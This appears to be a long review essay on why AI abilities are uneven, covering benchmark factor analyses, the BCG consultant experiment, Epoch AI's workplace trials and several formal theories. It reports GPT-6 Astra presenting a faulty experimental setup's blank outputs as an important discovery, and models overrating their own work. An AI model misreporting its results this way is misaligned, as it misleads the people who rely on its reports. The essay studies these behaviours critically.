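The figures come from Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) and Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh's *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026). They are not directly comparable, because the share depends on the benchmarks and models used. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* put the share at about half in a broader collection. It also identified a weaker second component, on which models scored higher if they were good at carrying out tasks on a computer but poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models on this component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude.

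A strong first component does not prove that models have a single general ability. Among children of different ages, vocabulary and running speed are correlated because both improve with age. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that size has a similar effect on language models. Larger models do better on almost everything, so the dominant factor may mostly reflect size. The factor disappeared when he analysed results from a public leaderboard with a method that accounted for size separately.

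Release dates have a similar effect. As Epoch AI acknowledges, almost any benchmark will rank a 2025 model above one from 2019, which raises the correlations. Comparing only models from the same period reduces this problem. Krakauer did this with four benchmarks. The first component accounted for 92% of the variation among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among four models released from September 2024, when systems trained to reason at length began to appear. The drop would fit with models becoming more specialised, but Krakauer cautions that four models are too few to establish a trend.

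Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on many tasks, so raising it improves them all. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want models that can do everything. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch AI takes the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on coding and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a result.

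### How models can share a factor and still be uneven

The general factor and the uneven profile are answers to different questions. A factor analysis compares models with one another, while a jaggedness profile compares a model with people. Suppose three generations of a model take three tests, on each of which human scores have a standard deviation of 20 points:

| | Mathematics | Reading | Visual puzzles |
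|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 | 50 | 5 |
| Model B | 60 | 70 | 25 |
| Model C | 80 | 90 | 45 |
| Average person | 50 | 60 | 65 |

Each generation gains 20 points on every test, so the tests correlate perfectly and one factor accounts for all the variation between the models. But Model C is 1.5 standard deviations above the average person in mathematics and reading, and 1 standard deviation below in visual puzzles. All three models have a J of about 1.18. A single factor can therefore account for all the progress without the models becoming any more even.

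The factor analysis does not show the weakness because it begins by subtracting the models' average score on each test. If every model is poor at visual puzzles, the average is low too, and subtracting it removes the shared weakness from the results. The weakness is visible when the models' scores are compared with human scores.

Real models behave somewhat like this. After finding the general factor, Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models three tests that psychologists use on people. In one, the test-taker opens boxes to find hidden tokens and has to avoid boxes that cannot contain one. Eleven people took a version with pictures of the boxes and scored 0.96 out of 1 at the easy level without a record of their moves. Several models scored near zero on the hard picture version even with a full record. Adding a text description of the same boxes helped a lot, in one case raising GPT-5's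 score from 0.63 to 0.99.

The models' overall scores on the three tests correlated strongly (0.86) with their scores on ordinary benchmarks. But for eight of the ten models, the versions of the tests that were hardest for people were not the hardest for the model, and sometimes the pattern was reversed. Only GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had difficulty with roughly the same versions as people did. These are early results from only ten models and eleven people, but they show both a general factor in the models' scores and a pattern of difficulty unlike people's.

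Results from one of the three tests, the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, are hard to reconcile with Hendrycks and colleagues' profile. The test-taker must work out an unstated rule for matching cards and notice when it changes. Hendrycks and colleagues used the test as their example of adaptation, an ability on which GPT-5 scored zero. Haznitrama and colleagues found that models did best on this test of the three, with several in the human range. The two groups may have set up the test or the models differently, so a zero in a profile could reflect how researchers tested an ability.

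### Why averages miss inconsistency

Most of these methods start from a model's average score on each task. Prunty and colleagues start from individual answers but do not compare answers to different wordings of the same question. Neither approach can therefore test Hassabis's other claim, that models can be inconsistent when a question is reworded. The two models that each answered 90% of reworded questions correctly would have the same J, although only one was inconsistent. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both got full marks for arithmetic, including school word problems, in Hendrycks and colleagues' profile, but other OpenAI models did worse on similar problems when Faghih and colleagues paraphrased them.

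The problem affects users as well as researchers. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) points out that people who judge a model by its average accuracy are poorly prepared when it answers one question correctly and then gives a confident wrong answer to another that looks almost the same.

A researcher could treat each wording as a separate task. This would detect a model that consistently struggled with one style, like the models that lost count when section signs replaced commas, but it would miss failures scattered across wordings. If a model fails one of ten wordings of every question, and the failures are spread evenly across the wordings, it scores 90% on each wording and its profile looks flat.

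A model's score can also depend on how it has to answer. Haznitrama and colleagues asked models to complete a pattern of symbols, either by choosing from eight options or by writing the answer themselves. On the same problems, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 56% with options and 38.5% without them, while GPT-5 scored 54% with options and 60.5% without them. Averaging the two formats would give Claude about 47% and GPT-5 about 57%, which would hide the effect of the format.

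Burnell and colleagues recommend varying the format of tests so that the quirks of one format do not distort the score. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend rephrasing questions to catch models that have memorised them. Both methods give a fairer average, but a researcher who reports only the average leaves out how inconsistent the model was across the variations.

Averages can hide differences between identical runs. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on the easy picture version of the box test averaged 0.41 over three runs of the same test, with a standard deviation of 0.38. Burnell and colleagues treat such variation as a source of uncertainty about a model's ability, which is reasonable for a capability profile. But for someone relying on the model, the variation is itself a fault. To measure it, researchers need to keep the result for every question, wording and run, and report both the model's average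 score and the share of questions it gets right every time.

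## Field studies of people working with uneven AI

Most benchmarks test a model alone. At work, people also have to choose which tasks to give the model and whether to trust its answers, and both are harder when its abilities are uneven. The 2023 experiment that produced the phrase "jagged technological frontier" measured how well skilled professionals coped. The final account, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026), appeared in *Organization Science* in March.

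### Two projects for 758 consultants

The participants were 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), about 7% of the firm's non-managerial consultants. The researchers randomly split them between two projects. Everyone first did a similar project without AI as a baseline. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and some training in writing prompts. GPT-4 was the most capable model available at the time. BCG counted the consultants' performance towards their annual bonuses, which gave them good reason to try hard.

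In the first project, 385 consultants developed a new shoe for a neglected market. Their 18 tasks included proposing ten ideas, dividing the market into segments and writing a press release. BCG and the researchers had checked beforehand that GPT-4 could do such work well from simple prompts. Three people graded each answer.

In the second project, the other 373 consultants advised the chief executive of an imaginary company on which of its brands had the most potential for growth. They had a spreadsheet of financial data and notes from interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet looked complete, but the interviews contained details that changed how the data should be read. The researchers designed this case so that GPT-4 would give the wrong answer if a consultant simply pasted in the instructions and files.

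| Measure | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe: quality of answers (1 to 10) | 4.38 | 5.68 | 5.86 |
| Shoe: share of tasks completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Shoe: minutes to reach the last task | 84 | 61 | 65 |
| Brands: correct recommendation | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Brands: minutes spent | 38 | 31 | 26 |
| Brands: coherence of the argument (1 to 10) | 5.86 | 6.90 | 7.33 |

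GPT-4 improved consultants' results on every measure of the shoe project. On the brand case, the consultants who used it finished sooner and wrote more persuasively, but were more often wrong. The paper's abstract says they were 19% less likely to be correct. The share of correct answers actually fell by 19 percentage points, from 84% to about 65%, a relative drop of about 23%.

The most worrying result is that graders, who did not know which brand was the right choice, gave higher coherence scores to consultants who had used GPT-4, even when the recommendation was wrong. Only about 20 people in the group without AI got the case wrong, so the size of this effect is uncertain. But wrong advice from consultants using GPT-4 would have more easily misled a manager who judges advice by how well it is argued.

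Training did not help the consultants on the brand case either. The trained group did worst, though its difference from the other GPT-4 group could be due to chance. Dell'Acqua and colleagues think the consultants who used GPT-4 relied on it too much. These consultants were free to reject its answer, and most consultants who worked without it solved the case.

### Why difficulty was a poor guide

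Dell'Acqua and colleagues argue that when two tasks look equally hard to a person, the model may be able to do only one of them. A consultant therefore can't find the hardest task it does well and safely give it anything that looks easier. GPT-4 was good at inventing products, which seems to require imagination, while some language models of the time struggled with basic sums, which machines are supposed to be good at. Tasks the model does well and tasks it does badly can also come up in the same piece of work, so a consultant who has just seen it do one well has a reason to trust it with the next.

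The evidence that the two projects were equally hard is weaker than the evidence for the gains and losses. BCG's professionals designed the projects to be similarly complex, but the researchers scored the first on quality and the second on whether the answer was correct, so the scores cannot show that the projects were equally hard. The researchers also did not mention a jagged frontier or describe the tasks in detail in the plan they registered before the experiment. The frontier is therefore an interpretation of the results, although random assignment still makes it likely that GPT-4 caused the differences between the groups.

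The study also included only one case beyond the frontier, which the researchers chose because GPT-4 would fail at it. The result shows that AI can make skilled people worse at their own work, but not how often this happens.

The experiment concerns unevenness across tasks. It did not test whether GPT-4 would change its answer if a consultant reworded the same request, which is the other half of Hassabis's complaint. But more than 240 consultants with access to GPT-4 worked on the same brand case, and BCG's software recorded every prompt and response. In principle, researchers could use those records to help measure how much the model's advice depended on how each person asked.

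### What has held up since 2023

GPT-4 is long obsolete, so the exact gains and losses measured with it are out of date. A current model might well solve the brand case from the files alone. But the finding that professionals could not tell when to stop trusting GPT-4 may still be relevant, since better models also make mistakes that are harder to spot.

The 2026 version of the paper includes two checks on the quality scores. In the first, five people trained in product design graded the shoe ideas for creativity without knowing that AI had helped with some of them. They rated the ideas from the two GPT-4 groups 12% and 14% higher than those from the group without AI, less than half the improvement in quality that the original graders found across all 18 tasks. In the second, three of the five graded the answers to every task, and the gains were 36% and 39%, larger than the original ones.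 These checks make it less likely that the original graders mistook smooth writing for quality, but they used the same consultants' answers, so they do not show that the experiment would give the same result with other people or a newer model.

Results from other experiments differ on who benefits. At BCG, the consultants who had done worse on the baseline project gained the most from using AI for the shoe project, but the stronger ones gained too. Dell'Acqua and colleagues compare this with a 2025 study of customer support by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, in which mainly the less skilled workers improved. But among small-business owners in Kenya, Otis and colleagues found that high performers benefited from AI advice while low performers tended to do worse. One possible reason is that business owners have to judge which advice to follow, and those who already run a business well judge better.

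### Epoch AI tests models on its own work

A more recent test used current models without human partners. In October 2026, Epoch AI, the research group behind the capability index, gave six models 11 tasks that its staff do. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, list five kinds of work: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of research projects. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background information as a new employee gets. It had one attempt at each task, with no help.

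Epoch's staff marked the results against a list of requirements for each task, the same ones they would apply to a colleague's work. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the highest average score, at 65%. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) still describes this as a failure, because Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of those pieces of work if a person had submitted it. The models may also have met mostly the easier requirements.

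In November, Epoch tested six recent models, including the successors to both leaders. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met the standard for employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. When analysing a data centre, two Claude models did reach the lower standard Epoch would expect of a contractor.

Most of the models' faults were in judgement. In the research tasks, they reused existing ideas, stopped at their first attempt and had trouble identifying the most important findings. They also rated their own work above better work by people. This is a problem for Hassabis's proposal that models should check a draft before answering, because a model that cannot recognise that its draft is worse than an alternative is unlikely to change it.

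In October, GPT-6 Astra was running a trial experiment on other AI models and set the limit on the length of their output too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported this as an important discovery about what the models could do. A person could also set the limit too low, but a careful researcher would wonder why so many answers were blank.

These results come from a single employer with its own tastes, and a few tasks can change the averages a lot. In a set of eleven tasks, scoring zero instead of full marks on two lowers a model's average by 18 points. Epoch also removed a simple chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that AI can do, the remaining ones will always make AI look unready, even as it takes over more of the work.

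### A near tie on benchmarks

GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 are the top two models on Epoch's capability index and have nearly the same score, but they were 17 points apart on Epoch's own work. Models with similar index scores can have different strengths, as the predecessors of these two did. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gave GPT-6 Astra an overall score of 166 and Fable 5.1 a score of 164. GPT-6 Astra set a record on the mathematics version of the index, but scored 164 to Fable 5.1's 167 on the software engineering version.

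Those differences are too small to explain the November gap on their own, and the predecessors had scored the same as each other on Epoch's work in October. A more likely explanation is that benchmarks tend to use tasks with answers that are easy to mark, while Epoch's work also requires a model to find the relevant background, use several tools and decide what matters. Two models that are equally good at questions with clear answers can still differ in these other skills.

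The ranking reverses on a different set of work tasks. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, tested the new models on a benchmark of 206 tasks in areas such as chip design, law, finance and biology. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, although they judged it bad at software engineering. So neither model is simply better at "real work", and an employer choosing between them would learn more by trying both on its own tasks than from either ranking.

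A stricter measure is the share of whole projects that a client would accept. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation, uses this measure in its Remote Labor Index, which tests AI on freelance jobs such as architecture, animation and data analysis. When the index launched, the best system completed 2.5% of the projects acceptably. The Center's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, an earlier model than the ones Epoch tested in November. Better software around the model may account for some of that increase. Professionals would find the system impressive in many respects, but it still failed at more than four in five of these jobs.

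### One weak step

Mollick, who helped design the consultants experiment, later argued that a model that does most of a job well may still be unable to do the job, because the weakest part of a system limits what the whole can do. He made this argument in *The Shape of AI*, a December 2025 essay in his newsletter, One Useful Thing.

His best example is the Cochrane review, a careful summary of all the research on a medical question. A team used GPT-4.1 to reproduce and update twelve reviews in two days. They estimated that this would have taken people about twelve years of work. The system screened more than 146,000 citations and was more accurate than human reviewers, but it could not open supplementary files or email researchers for unpublished data. Although these limits accounted for less than 1% of the errors, the reviews still needed an expert to deal with them.

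One weak step can greatly lower a model's chance of completing a job. If a job has ten steps that must all go right, and a model succeeds 99% of the time on nine of them but only 10% of the time on the last, it will complete the job about 9% of the time. Making the other nine steps perfect would raise that only to 10%, while improving the weak step to 99% would raise it to about 90%.

This is why Mollick expects AI's usefulness to grow in sudden jumps. He borrows the term "reverse salient" from Thomas Hughes, a historian of electrical systems, for a single problem that holds back everything around it. AI models could already summarise a book well, for instance, but they made dull slides because they had to write code to build them. Once Google had a good enough image generator, its NotebookLM program could draw each slide as a picture, and the presentations improved at once.

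Mollick also discusses an objection from the writer Tomas Pueyo, who argues that if AI keeps improving while people stay much the same, its worst abilities will eventually exceed ours and its unevenness will no longer matter. This is correct if every ability improves, but Mollick points out that models still do not learn permanently from new tasks, and that this may be harder to fix than AI companies expect. The models in Hendrycks and colleagues' profile scored zero for long-term memory storage, which supports Mollick up to 2025.

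By November 2026, judgement was the weak step Mollick noticed most. He asked Claude Fable 5.2 to recreate a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The model produced a website covering 35 major works, and Mollick found no major factual errors. But the first version was joyless, and the second was a childish game with bells to ring. The model also interpreted poems confidently without considering what Auden had said about them. It fixed each problem within minutes once Mollick pointed it out, but did not find any of them on its own. Mollick was not sure whether to blame the model, his own vague instructions or a difference in taste.

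He called the new model "Jagged AGI". In April 2025 he had used the same label for two much weaker systems, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5, because they were superhuman at some tasks and unreliable at others (quoted in Willison, 2025). The label evidently covers a wide range of ability, so it is a poor guide to how close a system is to matching people at everything.

### Choosing tasks and finding causes

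Dell'Acqua and Mollick want to know which tasks a worker should hand to AI, while Hassabis is asking what a system lacks, so the same failure can matter a great deal for one purpose and hardly at all for the other.

In the Cochrane example, giving the model an email account and access to the files might remove the obstacle without making the model more intelligent. That would solve the problem for someone planning the work, but Hassabis would have no reason to count the missing account as a gap in the system's cognitive abilities. Mollick's list of obstacles also includes clinical trials, which take time because patients have to take the drug and doctors have to monitor them, so even a perfectly consistent AGI would have to wait for the results.

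Hassabis would still call a model jagged if it sometimes got an easy sum wrong, even if an accountant could catch every mistake with a spreadsheet. The accountant mainly needs to know whether checking the model's work takes less time than doing the work without it.

The two accounts are most similar where a model fails to detect its own mistakes. Fable 5.2 could improve its website but did not detect that the site needed improving, and GPT-6 Astra did not detect that its setup was faulty. Both cases resemble Gemini's chess blunders, which Hassabis blamed on poor introspection.

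Researchers cannot determine from field studies whether Hassabis was right about the cause of AI's unevenness. In the experiment with consultants, a wrong recommendation could mean that GPT-4 had overlooked the interviews, that the consultant had never given them to it, or that the consultant had seen the problem and trusted the model anyway. All three would produce the same score. To distinguish these cases, researchers would have to read the record of each conversation, which would still show only what the model wrote. To find out why it overlooked an interview, they would have to experiment on the model itself, such as by changing one detail of the notes at a time or examining its internal calculations.

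## Theories of why AI abilities are uneven

Researchers have proposed several causes of jagged intelligence: the form in which text reaches a model, the tasks that developers reward, the mental processes that human writing leaves out, and limits that would affect any system that learns from examples. More than one could contribute, but they imply different remedies, so it matters which accounts for most of the unevenness.

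### Words in pieces

Tokenisation is the simplest explanation, but it covers the narrowest range of failures. A language model receives each token, or fragment of text, only as a number from a fixed list. *Jagged Intelligence*, a reference entry on Karpathy's idea, gives the example of "strawberry", which may reach a model as "str" and "awberry". The model would then receive two numbers, such as 496 and 20,317 (invented for illustration), which don't show that the first fragment contains one r and the second contains two. It can count the letters only if it has learned how each fragment is spelled, which ordinary writing rarely mentions. Writing the word out one letter at a time helps because each letter then gets its own number.

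If tokenisation is the cause, a model that receives single letters should not make these mistakes, and errors should be limited to tasks that depend on what is inside a fragment. But models have also failed to see that a car has to be at the car wash, which requires no spelling, so tokenisation cannot be a general theory. Even some counting errors are hard to explain this way. Models lost count of long rows of letters that were already separated by commas, where there was no word to take apart. A tokeniser may group letters with section signs differently from letters with commas, which could explain part of the difference between those two tests, but not the failures in both.

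The error that led Karpathy to write about jagged intelligence may have had another cause. *Jagged Intelligence* reports that an analysis of a model that ranked 9.11 above 9.9 found activity associated with the numbering of Bible verses. Verse 9:11 comes after 9:9, so the model may have applied a correct ordering rule in the wrong setting. Researchers can test an explanation like this by suppressing the activity and checking whether the error becomes rarer.

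### Rewards that a program can check

Karpathy attributes the unevenness to training. In a review of 2025, reproduced in *2025 LLM Year in Review* (2026), he wrote that language models' abilities "spike" near subjects where developers can use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

*The State Of LLMs 2025* explains that "verifiable" means a fixed procedure can label an answer right or wrong. For example, a model might be asked for the remainder when 7¹⁰⁰ is divided by 13, which is 9. The model writes many solutions, a program checks which of them end in 9, and training makes the steps in those solutions more likely. Nobody has to show the model how to break the problem down. It can learn habits such as working out intermediate results and going back after a mistake, because solutions with those habits reach 9 more often. The program can easily mark millions of attempts at a problem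 like this, but no such program can determine which of two funeral speeches is more fitting.

Karpathy saw no reason for language models' abilities to resemble people's, because human brains evolved for the survival of a tribe in the jungle, while developers train models to imitate text, earn rewards on puzzles and win users' votes. People who can do Olympiad mathematics can also do sums, so observers expect the same of a model, but different training could produce one ability without the other.

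Training with checkable rewards may also encourage guessing. If a program awards one point for a correct final answer and nothing for anything else, a guess with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 points on average, while "I don't know" earns none. This scoring would reward the habit Hassabis complained of, in which a model answers when it probably shouldn't. Developers could avoid this by penalising wrong answers.

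Verifiability alone explains less than it seems to. A program can check a chess move or a count of letters at least as easily as it can check a piece of software, yet in April 2026 Hassabis still called the leading models poor at games. Karpathy gave a fuller account on 20 April at AI Ascent, the investment firm Sequoia's event in San Francisco. He marvelled that a model could restructure a program of 100,000 lines and yet "tells me to walk to this car wash", as quoted in *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*.

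He now added two influences, which *From Vibe Coding to Agentic Engineering* summarises as what a lab decides to improve and what will make money. Labs build more training exercises for abilities that customers will pay for. His example was the large improvement at chess between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which he attributed to OpenAI adding chess games to the data for the first stage of training. He recommended that companies whose work can be checked, but which the labs have neglected, build exercises and train a model on them.

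Most accounts of the talk are secondhand. Karpathy himself posted a summary and a tidied transcript, but he noted that an AI model wrote both and that he had read them and found no glaring mistakes. His note is reproduced in MarketNews' *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary* (2026). The argument is the same across the sources.

The chess example is suggestive, but GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in many ways besides its chess data. The theory is also hard to refute once it includes the labs' choices, because if a model is bad at something a program can check, defenders can always say that the lab chose not to train it for that task. To test the theory, researchers would have to know the training data in advance. They could train copies of one model on different mixtures of exercises, predict where each copy would be strong, and then measure the results. Karpathy's account would be weakened if the strengths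 did not follow the exercises, or if training on mathematics alone improved a model equally at everything.

Small models let researchers control the training data. In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, Bhatia (2026) trains a language model from scratch on the 15 puzzle to demonstrate how jagged ability emerges. In this puzzle, a player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid until they are in order. The model's language has 17 symbols: one for each tile, one for the empty square and a full stop for a solved puzzle. Each training sentence gives the starting position in 16 symbols and then lists which tile moves at every step. The model isn't given the rules and learns only to predict the next symbol. Because Bhatia generated every sentence, he knows exactly what the model has and hasn't encountered, which outsiders cannot know about Gemini or Claude.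 The drawback is that the puzzle doesn't involve ambiguous wording, common sense or dealing with customers.

### Open-ended work

If checkable rewards drive progress, models should improve fastest on tasks whose answers are easy to mark and fall further behind on others. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) think this is happening, and in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* they describe "a growing chasm between AI performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks". They were discussing how to tell whether AI is close to automating AI research, and objected that most tests of this use tasks whose success is easy to verify.

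The evidence comes from CRUX, a project that tests AI agents on long, messy tasks. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes "shadow evaluations", in which researchers gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing for each question. They did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the questions. The original papers' authors graded the agents' papers and rejected both.

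The design solves a real problem by using judges who have just spent months on the same question. But these judges know what answer they reached and may undervalue a different approach. Two papers are also a small sample. Above all, although a single test can show that a chasm exists, it would take repeated tests to show that it is growing, which Kapoor and colleagues plan to run. Epoch AI's trials on its own work hint that the chasm may be shrinking, because the best average score rose sharply between October and November.

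The agents succeeded at engineering, where code either runs or fails, and struggled to decide what was worth finding out. These results fit Karpathy's account, but they fit others equally well, including the view that models lack an ability that research requires.

### Thinking that leaves no record

Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) argue in *Cognitive Dark Matter* that AI models acquire abilities poorly when those abilities leave few traces in text. Models learn mostly from what people write, and writing records the results of thought better than the thinking itself. A published proof, for example, seldom includes the author's abandoned attempts or the doubt that led to a correction. Mineault and colleagues call the poorly recorded abilities cognitive dark matter, by analogy with the unseen matter that holds galaxies together. Their list includes metacognition, switching strategy when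 circumstances change, lifelong learning, forming new explanations from observations, common sense about objects and people, and emotional intelligence.

Their main example is another failure at chess. They asked GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro to write a web application with three chess puzzles, each solvable by checkmate in one move. Each model had ten attempts. The models could write hundreds of lines of working code for a board with draggable pieces, but none could do the whole task reliably. Most often the positions were invalid. In one, it was White's turn although Black was in check, which the rules do not allow. The program had loaded a chess library that could have detected this. In separate sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the researchers repeatedly pointed out the failures, but the model kept composing positions by hand without using the library to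 check them.

Mineault and colleagues remark that a novice programmer might have had more trouble with the dragging but would at least have checked that the puzzles worked. They attribute the failure to poor metacognition, much as Hassabis did when Gemini played moves it had just called blunders. Their example is better evidence than his because others can repeat it and the model could have fixed the problem itself. They expected that newer models might get this task right, and did not base their argument on it.

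They also looked for the missing ability in how success rates fall as tasks get longer. If a model has the same chance p of completing each step, its chance of completing n steps is pⁿ. The philosopher Toby Ord noticed in 2025 that AI agents' results on software tasks roughly fitted this pattern. A system that notices and fixes its mistakes should do better on long tasks than the formula predicts.

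Mineault and colleagues measured this with two figures from METR, a group that evaluates AI systems. The figures are the task lengths at which a model succeeds 80% and 50% of the time, with length measured by how long the task takes a person. For a system with a constant risk of failure, the ratio of the first to the second is ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or about 0.32. A lower ratio means that success declines more slowly as tasks get longer.

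| | Ratio | If it completes one-hour tasks 80% of the time, it completes half of tasks lasting |
|---|---|---|
| Constant risk of failure | 0.32 | 3.1 hours |
| GPT-4 and later models | about 0.2 | 5 hours |
| People | 0.04 | 25 hours |

Between GPT-4 and Anthropic's Mythos, the task length at which models succeed half the time grew 240-fold, from 4 minutes to 16 hours, while the ratio stayed at about 0.2. Mineault and colleagues infer that newer models make fewer errors at each step but are no better at recovering from them. They credit the improvement from 0.32 to 0.2 to the extra training developers began giving models after the text-prediction stage.

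The human figure may not measure recovery from errors, though. If half of the people in a study could do every task of a certain kind, however long, and the other half could do none, the success rate would be 50% at every length. The curve would be flat even if nobody had corrected a mistake. A group of people with varied skills will produce some of this effect, and a single model may produce less of it. The people were also not more successful overall, since their success rate fell to 50% at about 90 minutes, compared with 16 hours for Mythos. To show that people are better at recovering, researchers would have to record what individual people and models do after they make errors.

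Mineault and colleagues also surveyed 37 benchmarks that labs reported when they released GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Nearly all tested abilities that AI had partly mastered, such as planning and logical reasoning. Only two tested less explored abilities: ARC-AGI-2, whose puzzles have unfamiliar rules, and a customer service test that requires understanding what another person knows. GPT-5.2 sorted the benchmarks, so the categories are rough, but the results match the gaps that Google DeepMind's researchers found in existing benchmarks.

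As a remedy, Mineault and colleagues propose training models on better records of human thinking, such as psychologists' models of how people make decisions, recordings of people's eye movements or of people thinking aloud as they work, and brain activity measured during a task. They want about 500 hours of such data for a first trial. They would keep today's neural networks and training methods, unlike LeCun and others who want a different kind of system.

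Their argument for brain data is the weakest part. They found that large brain-scanning datasets concentrate on vision and language, which AI handles well, and contain little about the abilities it lacks. But models became good at vision and language by training on vast numbers of images and texts, with hardly any use of brain scans, so the pattern does not show that scans of people reflecting on their mistakes would teach a model to do the same.

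Developers may also have a cheaper way to supply part of what is missing. Wherever answers can be checked, they could automatically reward models for stating confidence that matches their accuracy. If that made models notice their errors in many subjects, Karpathy's account would explain the weakness better than a lack of data about human thought. If models learned to report confidence accurately in mathematics but still made invalid chess puzzles, Mineault and colleagues would have the stronger case.

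### Gaps between known answers

In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, published in January 2026, the economist Joshua Gans shows that a system can be uneven even if its knowledge is scattered at random. He also asks what this means for a user who cannot see the weak spots. He does not address which abilities developers neglect.

He imagines all possible tasks along a line, with similar tasks close together. The AI system knows the right answer at scattered points, with an average of λ points per unit of length. For a task between two known points, it draws a straight line from one answer to the other and reads off its estimate. The right answers wander at random along the line: between tasks a distance d apart, they differ by an amount that averages zero and has variance d. Mathematicians call this a Brownian motion. For a task at x between known points a and b, the expected squared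 error is then

σ²(x) = (x − a)(b − x) / (b − a)

The error is zero at a known point and greatest halfway between two. Its average across a gap of length L is L/6.

Gans pictures the known points as the pylons of a bridge, with planks that sag more over longer spans. If the spans alternate between 2 and 8 metres, their average length is 5 metres. But someone crossing the bridge walks 80% of the distance on the long spans, so the average span underfoot is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. For the same reason, a benchmark with one question from each subject area can overstate how well a model will perform for users, if their tasks fall mostly in areas where the model has few known points.

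Doubling the number of pylons halves every span:

| | Original bridge | Twice as many pylons |
|---|---|---|
| Spans | 2 m and 8 m | 1 m and 4 m |
| Average span | 5 m | 2.5 m |
| Average span underfoot | 6.8 m | 3.4 m |
| Average squared error | 1.13 | 0.57 |
| Share of the walk on the longer spans | 80% | 80% |

Gans gives the benefit of using the system on a task as 1 − σ²(x)/q, where q is the squared error at which the user would do just as well without it. If q is 1, the original bridge is worth −0.13 on average, and a user who cannot tell the spans apart should stay off it. A user who can see the pylons could cross only the short spans and gain about 0.67 each time. With randomly spaced points, a user without this knowledge should adopt the system only if

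q ≥ 1/(3λ)

A test that weighted every gap equally would put the threshold at 1/(6λ), half as high, and so would recommend adoption too early.

The main result about scale is that relative unevenness persists as models grow. If a larger model simply has more known points scattered in the same random way, every gap shrinks in proportion, so the long gaps stay just as long relative to the average. Gans uses this to explain why surprising failures persist while benchmark scores rise. But the errors do get smaller, so a user with a fixed tolerance would eventually stop noticing the unevenness. In the example with q at 1, about 57% of tasks on the original bridge have an error above the user's limit, and none do after the number of pylons doubles.

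Developers could also place new knowledge where the gaps are longest. Spacing the original pylons evenly, 5 metres apart, would lower the average error from 1.13 to 0.83. Gans finds that this targeted work becomes more valuable relative to general growth as models get larger.

Gans's model accounts for unevenness across tasks better than for inconsistency under rewording, although he offers it as an explanation of both. In his formula, moving a task a small distance changes the expected squared error by at most that distance, so a system that is very reliable on one question must be nearly as reliable on its close neighbours. A changed name or a new separator can cause a sudden failure in the model only if a rewording that looks trivial to people moves the question a long way along the system's own line. That may be true, but the model does not explain why.

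Gans chose Brownian motion because it keeps the mathematics simple, and he doesn't claim that real tasks behave this way. Answers in his theory wander at random, so a system can never learn a rule for them, whereas a real model that has learned to add can do sums it has never seen. Learning general rules should make the worst errors shrink much faster than the average error as models grow, and his theory would fail if that happened.

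### A fixed amount of training

In May 2026, Shu and Wei proposed another formal theory, closer to Karpathy's account, in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation*. They treat training as a limited resource that abilities share unequally. Each training step adjusts the model's parameters in whichever direction most reduces its errors on the training task, which improves some abilities a great deal and hardly changes others.

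Shu and Wei define a budget B, the total size of all the adjustments made during training. They divide the adjustment at each step among the abilities according to how strongly it affects each one, and write Wᵢ for the total that goes to ability i. The shares add up to the budget:

W₁ + W₂ + … + Wₘ = B

If Gᵢ is how much ability i improves, their trade-off theorem has two parts:

G₁ + G₂ + … + Gₘ ≤ βB + e

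Gᵢ ≥ αWᵢ − e

Here α and β are the least and the most that an ability can improve per unit of training, and e is the approximation error, which is small when the steps are small. The budget limits the total improvement, and each ability has a guaranteed minimum improvement proportional to its share. If one ability's share grows by ΔW and the budget stays the same, the guaranteed improvements for the others fall by a total of α × ΔW.

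The theorem concerns guaranteed improvements, and actual improvements can behave differently. With a budget of 10, α at 0.5 and β at 1, if mathematics gets 8 units and planning gets 2, planning improves by between 1 and 2. If half a unit moves to mathematics, planning improves by between 0.75 and 1.5. The guaranteed improvement in planning is smaller, but the actual improvement could still be larger than under the first split. Developers can also enlarge the budget by training for longer.

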